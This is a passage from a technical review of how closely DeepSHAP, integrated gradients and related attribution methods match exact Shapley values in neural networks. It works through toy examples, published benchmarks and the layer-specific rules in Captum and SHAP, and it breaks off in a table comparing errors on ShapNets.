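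DASP comes closer to the Shapley values than the alternatives do, but it may still put many features in the wrong order. SVEHNN, a similar method that Pölsterl and colleagues tested, had a mean squared error more than 300 times smaller than occlusion's, yet its rank correlation with the exact values was only 0.69. DASP's rank correlation on the three 2019 networks may be higher or lower.

Using a single baseline of zeros limits how far these results carry over to normal use of DeepSHAP, which averages over tens or hundreds of baselines. The errors for individual baselines may partly cancel in the average, or they may all go in the same direction. Zeros are an odd choice for the DNA task in particular, since Shrikumar and colleagues had used shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines.

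### FastSHAP's comparisons

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to estimate Shapley values for the first in a single forward pass. Their accuracy test does not include DeepSHAP or integrated gradients, which they ran in a separate test.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP's accuracy on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, comparing it only with samplers and using KernelSHAP run to convergence as the reference. They reported its accuracy as the number of model evaluations a sampler needs to match it. On three of the datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations, and permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. This unit is easier to interpret than an RMSE and would suit DeepSHAP well. For the storm and the ordinary-day baseline, for instance, DeepSHAP's squared error equals the expected squared error from sampling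 about 80 random orders.

Jethani and colleagues included DeepSHAP and integrated gradients in their image test, which used ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network than LeNet-5, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette photographs. They divided each image into a 14 by 14 grid of superpixels. Because they considered reference Shapley values infeasible for images, they instead measured how classification accuracy changes as the regions a method ranks highest are added to the image (inclusion) or removed from it (exclusion). A good explanation scores high on inclusion and low on exclusion.

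| Method | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Minutes per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 454 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.9 |

DeepSHAP is within 0.01 of KernelSHAP in three of the four columns of scores, and it took about 1% of the time. These similar scores don't show that the two methods agree on individual images, because very different rankings of 196 regions can produce the same average accuracy. KernelSHAP also ran at its default settings, which allow about 2,400 coalitions for 196 features, and Jethani and colleagues describe its maps as noisy. Between the fast methods, DeepSHAP does better on inclusion and integrated gradients does better on exclusion, so neither is clearly better even on this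 indirect test.

Jethani and colleagues prove in the FastSHAP paper that when attributions miss the correct total, spreading the difference equally over all features always brings them closer to the true Shapley values. DASP's attributions for the parcel sum to 3.19, so each must fall by 0.06. The corrected values are 2.32, 1.39 and −0.71, and the RMSE drops from 0.077 to 0.045. DeepSHAP's total is already right, so the correction leaves its attributions unchanged.

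FastSHAP's accuracy varies widely between datasets. Alkhatib and Boström, in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, compared it with converged KernelSHAP on ten datasets and found Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 0.87. Noise in the reference cannot explain the lowest score, because an explainer trained directly on converged values reached 0.72 on the same dataset. The explained models were tree ensembles, so these figures do not apply to DeepSHAP on networks, but they suggest that three networks are a small sample for judging any fast method.

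### Agreement by eye

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) plot DeepSHAP beside KernelSHAP on ordinary dense networks in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*. They propose a way to split a model with yes-or-no inputs into effects of single features, effects of pairs and so on, then approximate Shapley values by dividing each pair's effect equally between its two features. To check this method, they trained four networks with three hidden layers each, on datasets with 13, 40, 80 and 233 features, and compared its attributions with those of DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, both using 500 baselines.

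In the plots, the three methods ranked the leading features similarly and gave them importances of similar size. The comparison covers one randomly chosen input per network, plus 12 more inputs for the network with 13 features, where Ferrere and colleagues report nearly equal importances.

Several choices make the agreement less informative than it looks. Each plot shows the ten features that rank highest under the new method, so a feature that only DeepSHAP ranks highly would not appear. For the largest network, the plot omits 223 of the 233 features. Ferrere and colleagues also rescaled each method's attributions by the sum of their absolute values, which hides differences in overall size, and they reported no error score. The new method cannot serve as a reference either, because its shortened decomposition reproduced only 66% of the variance in the output of the network with 80 features,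 compared with 93% for the smallest network.

Computing exact Shapley values as a reference for the smallest network would have taken almost no compute. Its 13 features are binary, so any mixture of an input and a baseline is one of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible inputs. Running the network once on each of them gives every value that the Shapley formula needs, for every input and any background set. The same method works for any network with up to about 20 binary features, and it would yield an RMSE and a rank correlation for thousands of explanations instead of a visual match on a dozen.

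### Applied studies

Researchers in the sciences often use DeepSHAP because exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute, and their papers tend to describe its assumptions instead of measuring their effect. *Assessment of non-intrusive sensing in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (2025) applies DeepSHAP to networks that estimate turbulent flow, and states that the calculation assumes independent features and a linear model. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, gives the same two assumptions. A deep network is not linear, so the values are approximate, but the stated assumptions don't indicate how large the error is. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026), a quantum physics study, notes that DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of DeepSHAP, gives only approximate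 values when the dependencies are nonlinear.

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, the quantum error correction study that compared DeepSHAP with exact values across a whole dataset, also defends the linear assumption. It argues that the network's internal structure can supply a good linear approximation around each input, even though linearity might seem crude, and that the results are then exact Shapley values of an approximated model.

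The last part of this defence is true of any attributions. For any list of numbers a₁, …, a_d, a model whose output rises by aᵢ whenever feature i is present is linear and has those numbers as its Shapley values. Even the poor estimate B from the example with four features is therefore an exact solution to an approximated model. The approximated model also has to behave like the network on the coalitions in between, and only a comparison with the network's own outputs can show whether it does. The dataset-wide comparison for the 12-input decoder came out well, so that study is better supported than one that relies on the argument alone.

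Boetius and colleagues argue that researchers have tested Shapley estimators either on toy-sized networks or on other kinds of model whose exact values are easy to compute, and that these may not represent real networks. The table below largely supports this concern for the two fast methods.

| Study and network | Features | Reference | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues, dense network, Parkinson's | 18 | Exact, 100 inputs | RMSE, Spearman | DeepSHAP (as Rescale) and integrated gradients both less accurate than DASP |
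| Ancona and colleagues, convolutional network, DNA | 200 | Sampling, 50 inputs | RMSE, Spearman | A mixture of DeepLIFT rules beats both, and DASP beats the mixture |
| Ancona and colleagues, LeNet-5, MNIST | 784 | Sampling, 50 inputs | RMSE, Spearman | Both well behind DASP |
| Jethani and colleagues, ResNet-50, photographs | 196 superpixels | None | Inclusion and exclusion | DeepSHAP better on inclusion, integrated gradients on exclusion |
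| Ferrere and colleagues, dense network | 13 | KernelSHAP, 12 further inputs | By eye | DeepSHAP nearly equal to KernelSHAP |
| Ferrere and colleagues, four dense networks | 13, 40, 80, 233 | KernelSHAP, one input each | By eye | Similar ordering and sizes for the leading features |
| *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, error-correction network | 12 | Exact, 14,000 data points | Correlations between attributions | Patterns look similar for DeepSHAP |

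Two other papers report errors for DeepSHAP, but not on ordinary trained networks. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) compares explanations on untrained models with random weights, and the HarsanyiNet paper reports RMSE on its own special architecture. For transformers, Fumagalli and colleagues computed exact values on a small language task and a vision task. These values would serve as a reference for the fast methods, but the researchers used them to score samplers.

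### Is DeepSHAP or expected gradients closer?

The scored evidence does not answer this question. Ancona and colleagues do not state in their text how Rescale ranks against integrated gradients on any of their three networks, and the comparisons by eye did not include a gradient method. The table has no score for expected gradients with a real background set. The mathematics does give part of the answer, because the two methods must tie on some networks.

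Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. As with the parcel's single ReLU, the average slope of each unit's nonlinearity along the line from baseline to input equals its Rescale multiplier. The output only adds the units up, so integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give the same attributions for every input and baseline. This holds for ReLUs and for smooth nonlinearities alike. (If the explained output is a probability, the final conversion is a further nonlinearity, and the tie can break.)

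Averaging over a background set preserves the tie, so on such a network expected gradients converges to DeepSHAP's answer. With a finite number of draws n, its expected squared error is

(DeepSHAP's error)² + (variance of one draw)/n.

DeepSHAP run on the whole background set is therefore always at least as accurate, on average, as expected gradients on the same set. In the parcel example with two baselines, expected gradients with 100 draws has a typical error of 0.108 on the storm, against 0.042 for DeepSHAP. Expected gradients needs about 570 draws to reduce its noise to the size of the bias, while DeepSHAP needs two backward passes. The advantage shrinks if DeepSHAP uses only a random part of a large background set, because its result then also varies from run to run.

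The second tie holds for a ReLU network of any depth that has no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), when the baseline is all zeros. Every unit is then at zero for the baseline, so the Rescale multiplier of a ReLU is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, the same as its ordinary gradient. Rescale therefore gives the input times the gradient. Integrated gradients gives the same result, because moving along the line from zero to the input scales all the weighted sums by the same factor and never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line. Network A is one such network, and both methods gave 3 and −1 on it.

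Most trained networks have bias terms, so the tie is rarely exact. But where those terms are small compared with the weighted sums, a baseline of zeros will make the two methods look more alike than baselines from the data would. This is another reason not to expect much from the 2019 results on this question, even with the plotted curves.

On deeper networks with bias terms, either DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP can be closer to the Shapley value. Among the small networks with two layers of ReLUs, each method was exact on one where the other was wrong. DeepSHAP is therefore not always further off, even though the review of additive attribution methods for fluid dynamics describes it as a one-step approximation of GradientSHAP, in which an average replaces the gradient at each point along the line.

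DeepSHAP still has the advantage when compute is limited, because expected gradients has to approximate an integral as well as average over baselines, as *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out. Integrated gradients is fast in the FastSHAP timings, but this doesn't contradict the point, because plain integrated gradients uses only one baseline.

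For trained networks with several layers, the evidence for preferring either method on accuracy comes from a single test on three small networks, with 200 inputs and one baseline. The published account of that test does not report which method was more accurate.

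## Does the error grow with feature interactions and depth?

The tests on trained networks cover too few models to predict the error on a new one. If the error depended on a measurable property of a network, a user could check that property first. The obvious candidates are strong feature interactions and many layers.

### A unit that needs every feature

Take n yes-or-no features, a baseline of all zeros, an input of all ones, and a single ReLU:

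u(x) = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − W + 1),

where W is the sum of the weights and every weight is at least 1. With all features present, the weighted sum is 1 and so is the output. Without feature i, the sum is 1 − wᵢ, which is zero or less, so the output is 0. Removing more features lowers the sum further. The unit therefore computes a logical AND, in which no feature has any effect unless all the others are present.

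In every order, the feature that enters last gets all the credit. Each feature is last in 1/n of the orders, so every Shapley value is 1/n, whatever the weights.

The sum rises by W and the output by 1, so DeepSHAP's multiplier is 1/W and feature i gets wᵢ/W. Integrated gradients gives the same share because the two methods agree on any single ReLU. With weights (9, 1), both give 0.9 and 0.1, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5.

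With weights (5, 5), all three methods give 0.5 and 0.5. The two units have the same output on every coalition, so their features interact in the same way, yet the error is 0.4 per feature in the other unit and zero in this one. The fast methods would show no error in a test on AND units with equal weights.

For this unit, the relative squared error (the total squared error divided by the sum of the squared Shapley values) equals the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. For weights 9 and 1 it is 16/25 = 0.64. If half the weights are 9 and half are 1, it stays at 0.64 for 2, 10 or 100 features, so adding features does not by itself increase the relative error. RMSE falls from 0.4 to 0.08 to 0.008 because each feature's share of the credit gets smaller. But the largest possible relative error grows with the number of features. If one of n weights is much larger than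 the others, its feature gets nearly all the credit and the relative squared error approaches n − 1, which is 1 for two features and 9 for ten.

Interaction strength cannot fully predict the error because it depends only on the model's outputs for coalitions, whereas the fast methods also depend on the gradients at points between them or on the network's structure. For a single ReLU, however, the fast methods are exact whenever the features do not interact, because then either only one feature matters or the ReLU stays on (or off) for every coalition.

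### When the error grows with the interaction

For some functions, the error is proportional to the interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros. The Shapley value splits the interaction term I = x₁x₂² equally, giving x₁ + I/2 to the first feature and I/2 to the second. Integrated gradients gives x₁ + I/3 and 2I/3, so each attribution is off by I/6.

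At the input (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, and integrated gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67. At (1, 3), where the interaction is 9, the Shapley values are 5.5 and 4.5, but integrated gradients gives 4 and 6, so it ranks the wrong feature first. The error comes from the exponent, since integrated gradients is exact on the plain product x₁x₂.

### Separating positive and negative contributions

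At a single ReLU, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule can remove part of the error. Besides the two runs that Rescale uses, it evaluates the ReLU once with only the contributions that raise the sum and once with only those that lower it.

The 2019 test by Chen and colleagues on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a baseline of zeros and inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, also included the original RevealCancel. The modified version, RevealCancel-Mean, came much closer than Rescale to the exact Shapley values, but its mean absolute error was only modestly lower than that of the original RevealCancel. Its name suggests that it divides the features at their mean contribution instead of at zero. The computation needed grows at the same rate for both versions.

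The input (600, 300, −400, −200) shows where the improvement comes from. The sum is 100 at the baseline and 400 at the input. The ReLU is on at both, so Rescale treats the unit as linear. But the ReLU turns off in several coalitions. With x₃ alone, for example, the sum is −300 and the output is 0, so x₃ lowers the output by 100 instead of the 400 it would in a linear unit.

RevealCancel accounts for part of this effect:

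1. The positive group (x₁ and x₂) adds 900 to the sum. If it enters first, the output rises from 100 to 1,000. If it enters second, the output rises from 0 to 400. The average rise is 650.
2. The negative group subtracts 600. If it enters first, the output falls from 100 to 0. If it enters second, it falls from 1,000 to 400. The average fall is 350.
3. Each group's total goes to its members in proportion to their contributions to the sum, so x₁ gets two thirds of 650.

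| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 475 | 242 | −275 | −142 | 0 |
| Rescale | 600 | 300 | −400 | −200 | 92 |
| RevealCancel | 433 | 217 | −233 | −117 | 33 |

The remaining error comes from interactions within each group, which RevealCancel ignores. When all contributions have the same sign, there is only one group, so RevealCancel gives the same attributions as Rescale. It therefore does not reduce the error for the AND unit with weights (9, 1).

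Dividing the features at the mean can reduce the error in such cases. For the input (−900, −100, −100, −100), any one feature is enough to bring the output from 100 to 0, so each has a Shapley value of −25. Rescale and RevealCancel both give −75 to the first feature and about −8 to each of the others. Dividing at the mean contribution of −300 separates the first feature from the rest and gives it −50 and the others about −17 each, which halves the error.

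The 2019 test used a single function, so it does not show how the errors change as interactions get stronger. Changing the constant 100 would be a convenient way to vary the interaction strength. At 4,000, the ReLU would be active for every possible input, and all the rules would be exact.

### One hidden layer: errors add up or cancel

A network with one hidden layer and a linear output computes f(x) = c + Σ aₖuₖ(x), where uₖ is the output of hidden unit k and aₖ is its weight in the final sum. The Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values, as *Shapley Explanation Networks* proves for linear layers in general. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients also add up across hidden units, so for each feature

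error in f = Σ aₖ × (error in uₖ).

The errors can therefore cancel, accumulate or change the sign of a feature's attribution. Let u = ReLU(9x₁ + x₂ − 9) and u′ = ReLU(x₁ + 9x₂ − 9), which both compute an AND. The table shows attributions for the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients give the same attributions on all three networks.

| Network | Output | Shapley values | Fast methods |
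|---|---|---|---|
| u + u′ | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| u − u′ | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| u′ − 0.3x₁ | 0.7 | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.9 |

In the first network, the two errors cancel. The second network outputs 0 for every combination of yes-or-no features, so it has no feature interactions, but each attribution is wrong by 0.8. In the third, the fast methods give x₁'s attribution the wrong sign.

For a single ReLU, neither fast estimate can have the wrong sign. The ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so adding feature i changes the output by an amount between 0 and wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). The Shapley value and both fast estimates all lie in that range. A sign error requires at least two units that change the output in opposite directions when feature i is added.

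With many units, errors could partly cancel, making the total error small compared with the output. Suppose 100 AND units each contribute 1 to the output, and each has an error of 0.4 for the same feature. If the signs of the errors are random, the total error is typically about 4, on an output of 100. If the signs all agree, it is 40. Training does not make the signs random, because units often learn related patterns, so these figures give only a range for the error.

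### What a second hidden layer adds

With two hidden layers, the method multiplies each first-layer error by the second layer's multipliers, which can shrink or enlarge it. The second layer also introduces composition error. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues names both as sources of DeepLIFT's bias.

We can isolate the effect of depth using AND units with equal weights, because DeepSHAP is exact on each unit alone. The single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) computes the AND of four features, and DeepSHAP correctly gives each feature 1/4. Three layers of units of the form ReLU(a + b − 1) can compute the same function. The first unit combines x₁ and x₂, the second combines that result with x₃, and the third combines that result with x₄. DeepSHAP splits each unit's credit equally between its two inputs, so it gives 1/2 to x₄, 1/4 to x₃, and 1/8 each to x₁ and x₂.

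The relative squared error grows with the length of this chain, from 0 for two features to 0.125 for three, 0.375 for four and 2.33 for ten. Integrated gradients is exact at every length, because the chain and the single unit compute the same function for all feature values between 0 and 1.

The error depends on whether some features pass through more nonlinearities than others, not on depth alone. A network that combines x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then combines the two results, also has more than one layer, but DeepSHAP gives each feature 1/4. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* criticizes DeepSHAP for the same dependence on wiring seen in networks B and C.

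Every unit in a ShapNet computes exact Shapley values, so comparing shallow and deep ShapNets measures the error from composing units in trained models. The HarsanyiNet paper reports the RMSE of built-in explanations against exact Shapley values for both versions, trained on five datasets.

| Dataset | Shallow: accuracy | Shallow: RMSE | Deep: accuracy | Deep: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 93.9% | 0.891 |
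| CIFAR-10 | 20.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 73.5% | 0.409 |
| Census | 84.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 84.7% | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 57.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 59.7% | 0.127 |
| TV news | 79.7% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.5% | 0.239 |

The errors are only rounding for the shallow networks but exceed rounding for the deep ones, even on the census data, where the extra layers raised accuracy by barely half a percentage point. The RMSEs are not comparable across datasets. For the two image datasets, the reference covers 12 randomly chosen positions per image, and the table gives the best of ten training runs. The comparison covers only two depths and omits DeepSHAP, whose shares at each unit are less accurate to begin with.

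### Is there a limit on the error?

The known theorems describe when layer-by-layer methods are exact and which properties they keep. *Shapley Explanation Networks* proves that its deep version satisfies completeness and assigns zero attribution to missing features. The 2021 DeepSHAP proofs by Chen and colleagues cover only completeness and linear layers. None of these results bounds the error in a nonlinear network, and there seems to be no published bound for DeepSHAP.

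For networks made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, we can derive a crude bound:

1. The slope of the output with respect to feature i is a sum over all paths through the network from that feature to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise.
2. DeepSHAP's multiplier is the same sum, except that each ReLU contributes a factor between 0 and 1.
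3. Each step in the Shapley calculation changes one feature, so the resulting change in output is xᵢ − bᵢ times an average slope.
4. The Shapley value, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients therefore all equal xᵢ − bᵢ times a number within the same range. The width of that range is the sum of the absolute values of all the path products.

The error on feature i is at most that width times |xᵢ − bᵢ|. For network A, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (3, 1), the bounds are 3 and 1, and the actual errors are both 0.5.

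The bound quickly becomes useless in deeper networks. The mortality network that Chen and colleagues explained in 2021 has four hidden layers of 100 units, so each feature has 100 million paths to the output. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.1, the bound would be 1,000 times the change in the feature, and another layer of the same size would multiply it by ten. The actual error may grow much more slowly, because most of the path products would cancel or pass through ReLUs that are off.

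### How many features interact in trained networks?

The HarsanyiNet paper describes interactions as ANDs, also called Harsanyi interactions. The interaction I(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in S are present:

I(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − Σ I(L), summed over all smaller non-empty subsets L of S.

In the parcel example with the ordinary-day baseline, the storm alone adds 2 days and the holiday alone adds 1, but together they add 4, so their interaction is 1. The storm–express and holiday–express interactions are both −1, and the interaction of all three features is 1. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so the storm gets 2 + ½ − ½ + ⅓ = 2.33.

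A model with n features can have up to 2ⁿ such interactions. In the HarsanyiNet paper, Chen and colleagues computed the interactions in trained dense networks and two convolutional networks, ResNet-32 and VGG-16, using census records, television news clips and MNIST digits. Only a few interactions were large, and most were close to zero. For MNIST, they used eight random regions from each digit, which gives 256 interactions, so they could not detect interactions among more than eight regions.

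Fumagalli and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2026, finding that interactions among five or more features remain active in a vision transformer and in DistilBERT, a language model, but are negligible in most of their tree models. Part of their evidence comes from a sampling method that assumes such interactions are exactly zero. Its error was about 15 times LeverageSHAP's on the vision transformer and 21 times on DistilBERT, but one-fiftieth of LeverageSHAP's on a tree model of cancer data. They also measured how much of each model's variation came from interactions of each size, and in the networks a substantial amount came from interactions among more than five features.

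These findings can both be true, because one is about the number of large interactions and the other is about how many features each involves. For example, a network could have only three large interactions, each among ten features.

The two groups also measure interactions differently. Fumagalli and colleagues use *Fourier interactions*, which depend on whether the number of present features in a set is odd or even. A formula in their paper converts between the two descriptions. Write α_S for the AND interaction of the set S and β_T for the Fourier interaction of the set T. Then

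β_T = (−1)^|T| × Σ α_S / 2^|S|, summed over all sets S that contain T.

One AND interaction among ten features thus becomes 1,024 Fourier interactions of equal size, and 62% of them involve five or more features. A network with very few AND interactions can therefore have many Fourier interactions. The formula also shows that a Fourier interaction among five features can arise only from AND interactions that include all five. The two transformers must therefore contain some high-order ANDs, but possibly only a few. Neither group tested the other's networks, so whether transformers also have few large AND interactions remains open.

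The shortened decomposition by Ferrere and colleagues provides a third measurement because it includes only single-feature and pairwise effects. The table shows how much of the variance in each model's output the decomposition reproduced.

| Features | Effects included | Dense network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | single and pairs | 93% | 93% |
| 40 | single and pairs | 79% | 87% |
| 80 | single and pairs | 66% | 66% |
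| 233 | single only | 72% | 97% |

The simple effects account for most of the variation but leave 7% to 34% unexplained in the three networks where the approximation included pairs. Some of this remainder may come from the fitting procedure, which penalizes large coefficients, so it is not an exact measure of higher-order interactions. More was unexplained for the networks than for the trees on two of the four datasets, which fits the difference Fumagalli and colleagues found, though less strongly.

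This evidence suggests that large errors are possible in trained networks, because interactions among many features occur and leave more room for uneven shares. It doesn't show how uneven the shares are, since the AND units with weights (9, 1) and (5, 5) would give the same results in all three measurements.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

The question is hard to settle because few experiments vary interaction strength, depth or training time and measure the fast methods' errors against exact values. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) varies interaction strength, but it tests a sampler from Captum, a library of attribution methods. The model contains interactions among up to six features, with a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 2 on the interaction terms. With 25 or 100 samples, the sampler's errors grew with the coefficient. They were also much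 larger when the baseline was the 97.5th percentile of the data, which makes the interactions stronger, than when it was the average.

These errors come from variance, not bias. When features interact strongly, a feature's contribution depends heavily on when it enters, so a sampler must average over more orders. In an AND of n features, each feature contributes 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Estimating its Shapley value with a standard error of 10% of that value takes 100 × (n − 1) random orders, which is 100 for two features and 900 for ten. If an experiment raised interaction strength but kept the number of reference samples fixed, the measured error of DeepSHAP would therefore rise even if its bias stayed the same.

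Exact reference values avoid this problem, and they would take little computation on the 13-feature dataset that Ferrere and colleagues used. A researcher could train networks with one to five hidden layers on it, save each network at several points during training, and compute the relative squared error of both fast methods for thousands of inputs. The one-hidden-layer networks would also help check the software, since DeepSHAP and expected gradients must agree there given enough draws.

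## What happens on layers that DeepSHAP's rules do not cover?

The toy networks so far contained only weighted sums and ReLUs. Many trained networks also multiply activations together, pick the largest of several values or normalize a whole layer at once. The Rescale rule divides the change in one output by the change in one input, so it suits a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity with a single input, such as a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh. An operation that combines several changing inputs needs a rule for splitting the credit among them. Without one, the software uses the ordinary gradient, which DeepLIFT was designed to replace.

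### How the software chooses a rule

DeepExplainer in the SHAP library and DeepLiftShap in Captum are two widely used programs that compute DeepSHAP for PyTorch networks. According to Captum's source code, DeepLiftShap runs the input and the baseline through the network together, records the values that enter and leave certain layers, and replaces the gradients of those layers on the backward pass. These layers come from a fixed list, which assigns the Rescale rule to eight one-input nonlinearities and has separate entries for max pooling and softmax. The code also handles some plain function calls, including products, divisions, matrix multiplications and maxima. Every other operation keeps its ordinary gradient, and the user gets no warning.

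For a linear layer, the ordinary gradient is the correct multiplier. But the list can omit operations that the Rescale rule would suit. One example is SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that also takes one input. Because SiLU is not on the list, DeepSHAP uses only its slope at the actual input.

Whether DeepSHAP can apply a rule also depends on how the programmer writes the network. In the pull request for SHAP's PyTorch version, gabrieltseng explained that the program works backward through the network's modules, the building blocks a programmer declares, because PyTorch no longer exposed the values stored in its more detailed record of operations. With that design, the program cannot attach a rule to a nonlinearity written as a bare function call.

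### Max pooling and products

Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small window. Suppose two activations rise from a baseline of (0, 0) to (5, 4). The maximum is 5 if only the first rises, 4 if only the second rises and 5 if both do, so the Shapley values are 3 and 2. Captum's rule for pooling layers compares the input and baseline runs and assigns the whole change to the position of the maximum in whichever run has the larger one, so the attributions are 5 and 0.

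Captum handles the same calculation better if the programmer takes the maximum of the two arrays with a function call. It then averages over the two orders in which the arrays can change, and the attributions are 3 and 2. According to a comment in the code, SHAP's DeepExplainer splits two-input operations in the same way.

This averaging rule is an exact Shapley calculation with two players. When a product uv goes from 0 × 0 to 3 × 2, each factor gets 3. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by each factor's change would give 6 to each, for a sum of 12, which is twice the actual change. For a matrix multiplication, the rule multiplies each matrix's change by the average of the other matrix's values at the input and the baseline. If both factors are weighted sums of the features, the product is a quadratic function of the features, so the attributions are their exact Shapley values.

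Errors appear when a network chains several products. For x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zeros and every input equal to 1, multiplying x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃ gives attributions of ¼, ¼ and ½, although each Shapley value is ⅓. For x₁²x₂ with the same baseline and inputs, squaring x₁ first gives the correct ½ and ½, but computing x₁ × (x₁ × x₂) gives ¾ and ¼.

### Softmax and attention

Softmax turns a list of scores zᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1:

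wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

In a softmax, raising one score lowers all the other weights, so every output depends on every input. Captum's rule for softmax layers treats each weight as a function of its own score alone. Suppose two scores go from (0, 0) to (2, 0.01), and we explain the second weight, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The large rise in the first score causes the fall, and the Shapley values are −0.382 for the first score and +0.002 for the second. Captum's rule gives 0 for the first and −0.380 for the second. Its separate rule for softmax function calls, which works through exponentials, a sum and a division, gives the same result here. If the second score does not change, both attributions are 0 although the weight still falls by 0.38.

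Integrated gradients gives −0.382 and +0.002 on the first example. Expected gradients therefore needs no special rules for such operations, although it still has its usual bias and sampling noise.

A user can often avoid the softmax at the end of a classifier by explaining the logit, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have softmaxes inside their *attention* layers. An attention layer multiplies activations to compare positions in the input, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average another set of activations. One word can therefore change both the scores and the activations being averaged. If the programmer writes these steps separately, Captum applies its rules to each. PyTorch also has a single function that performs all the steps. Captum's list omits that function, so it keeps its ordinary gradient.

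### Normalization

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a layer's activations from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Captum's list omits the built-in LayerNorm layer, so it too keeps its ordinary gradient. (Captum does have rules for a normalization written out with squares, reciprocal square roots and products.)

Suppose the baseline activations are all zero and the actual ones are 3, 1 and −1. The first normalized value rises from 0 to 1.22. Multiplying its ordinary gradient by the three activations gives 0.31, −0.20 and −0.10, which sum to zero apart from rounding and so account for none of the rise. The sum is zero for any activations when the baseline is all zeros, because scaling the activations by the same positive factor leaves the normalized values unchanged. The small constant that prevents division by zero makes a negligible difference.

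*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. Batch normalization, common in image networks, causes less trouble because it uses stored averages at prediction time, which makes it linear. SHAP's documentation warns that the network must not be in training mode when DeepExplainer runs, since batch normalization behaves differently in that mode.

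### What the additivity check can detect

SHAP and Captum can both test completeness. SHAP does this by default through its check_additivity setting, while Captum reports the gap for each pair of input and baseline only if the user asks for it. In the LayerNorm example the gap would be 1.22, so the test would reveal the problem.

*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for the genomics library tangermeme, examines a network that predicts where a protein binds to a DNA sequence of 2,114 letters. For the predicted total of bound fragments, the attributions summed correctly to within rounding. For the predicted profile along the sequence, the sums were off by 0.66 to 1.40 over 20 baselines, and the library printed a warning. The error came from a custom layer that multiplies each score by its softmax weight. The library did not recognize this layer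 as nonlinear, so it used the layer's ordinary gradient. Registering the layer for the Rescale rule reduced the errors to about 10⁻⁷.

The corrected sum does not show that the Rescale rule suits softmax. Each output still depends on every score, but the rule assigns the whole change in an output to the score in the same position. The total is correct because multiplying Δinput by Δoutput/Δinput always returns Δoutput. Registering almost any layer this way would remove the warning, provided its inputs and outputs have the same shape and all its inputs differ from the baseline. The max-pooling attributions of 5 and 0 and the softmax attributions of 0 and −0.380 also have correct totals.

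A failed check can also be a false alarm. Tangermeme's documentation shows Captum reporting gaps of −2.3 to −3.8 for the total-count prediction, although the two libraries' attributions agreed. The user had supplied a standard correction for DNA letters that by design changes the sum of the attributions, and Captum measured the gap after applying it. A developer on GitHub switched off the check to get round a SHAP bug, but noted that the resulting values might be inaccurate.

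### ShapNets and an implausibly large error

Two papers compare DeepSHAP with accurate Shapley values on networks made of unusual operations. *Shapley Explanation Networks* uses networks called ShapNets, whose modules output the Shapley values of their own inputs. For two inputs a and b, a module computes these values by running a small dense network on (a, b), (a, 0), (0, b) and (0, 0). A shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many modules, and a deep one passes them to further modules. With 16 features, the deep design has four layers of eight modules.

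The table gives the average error for trained models. The score is the mean absolute error per feature divided by the sum of the Shapley values, so a score of 1 means that the average error on one feature is as large as the whole change in output.

| Task and design | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples | KernelSHAP, default samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, deep | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Synthetic, shallow | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
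| Yeast, deep | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 |
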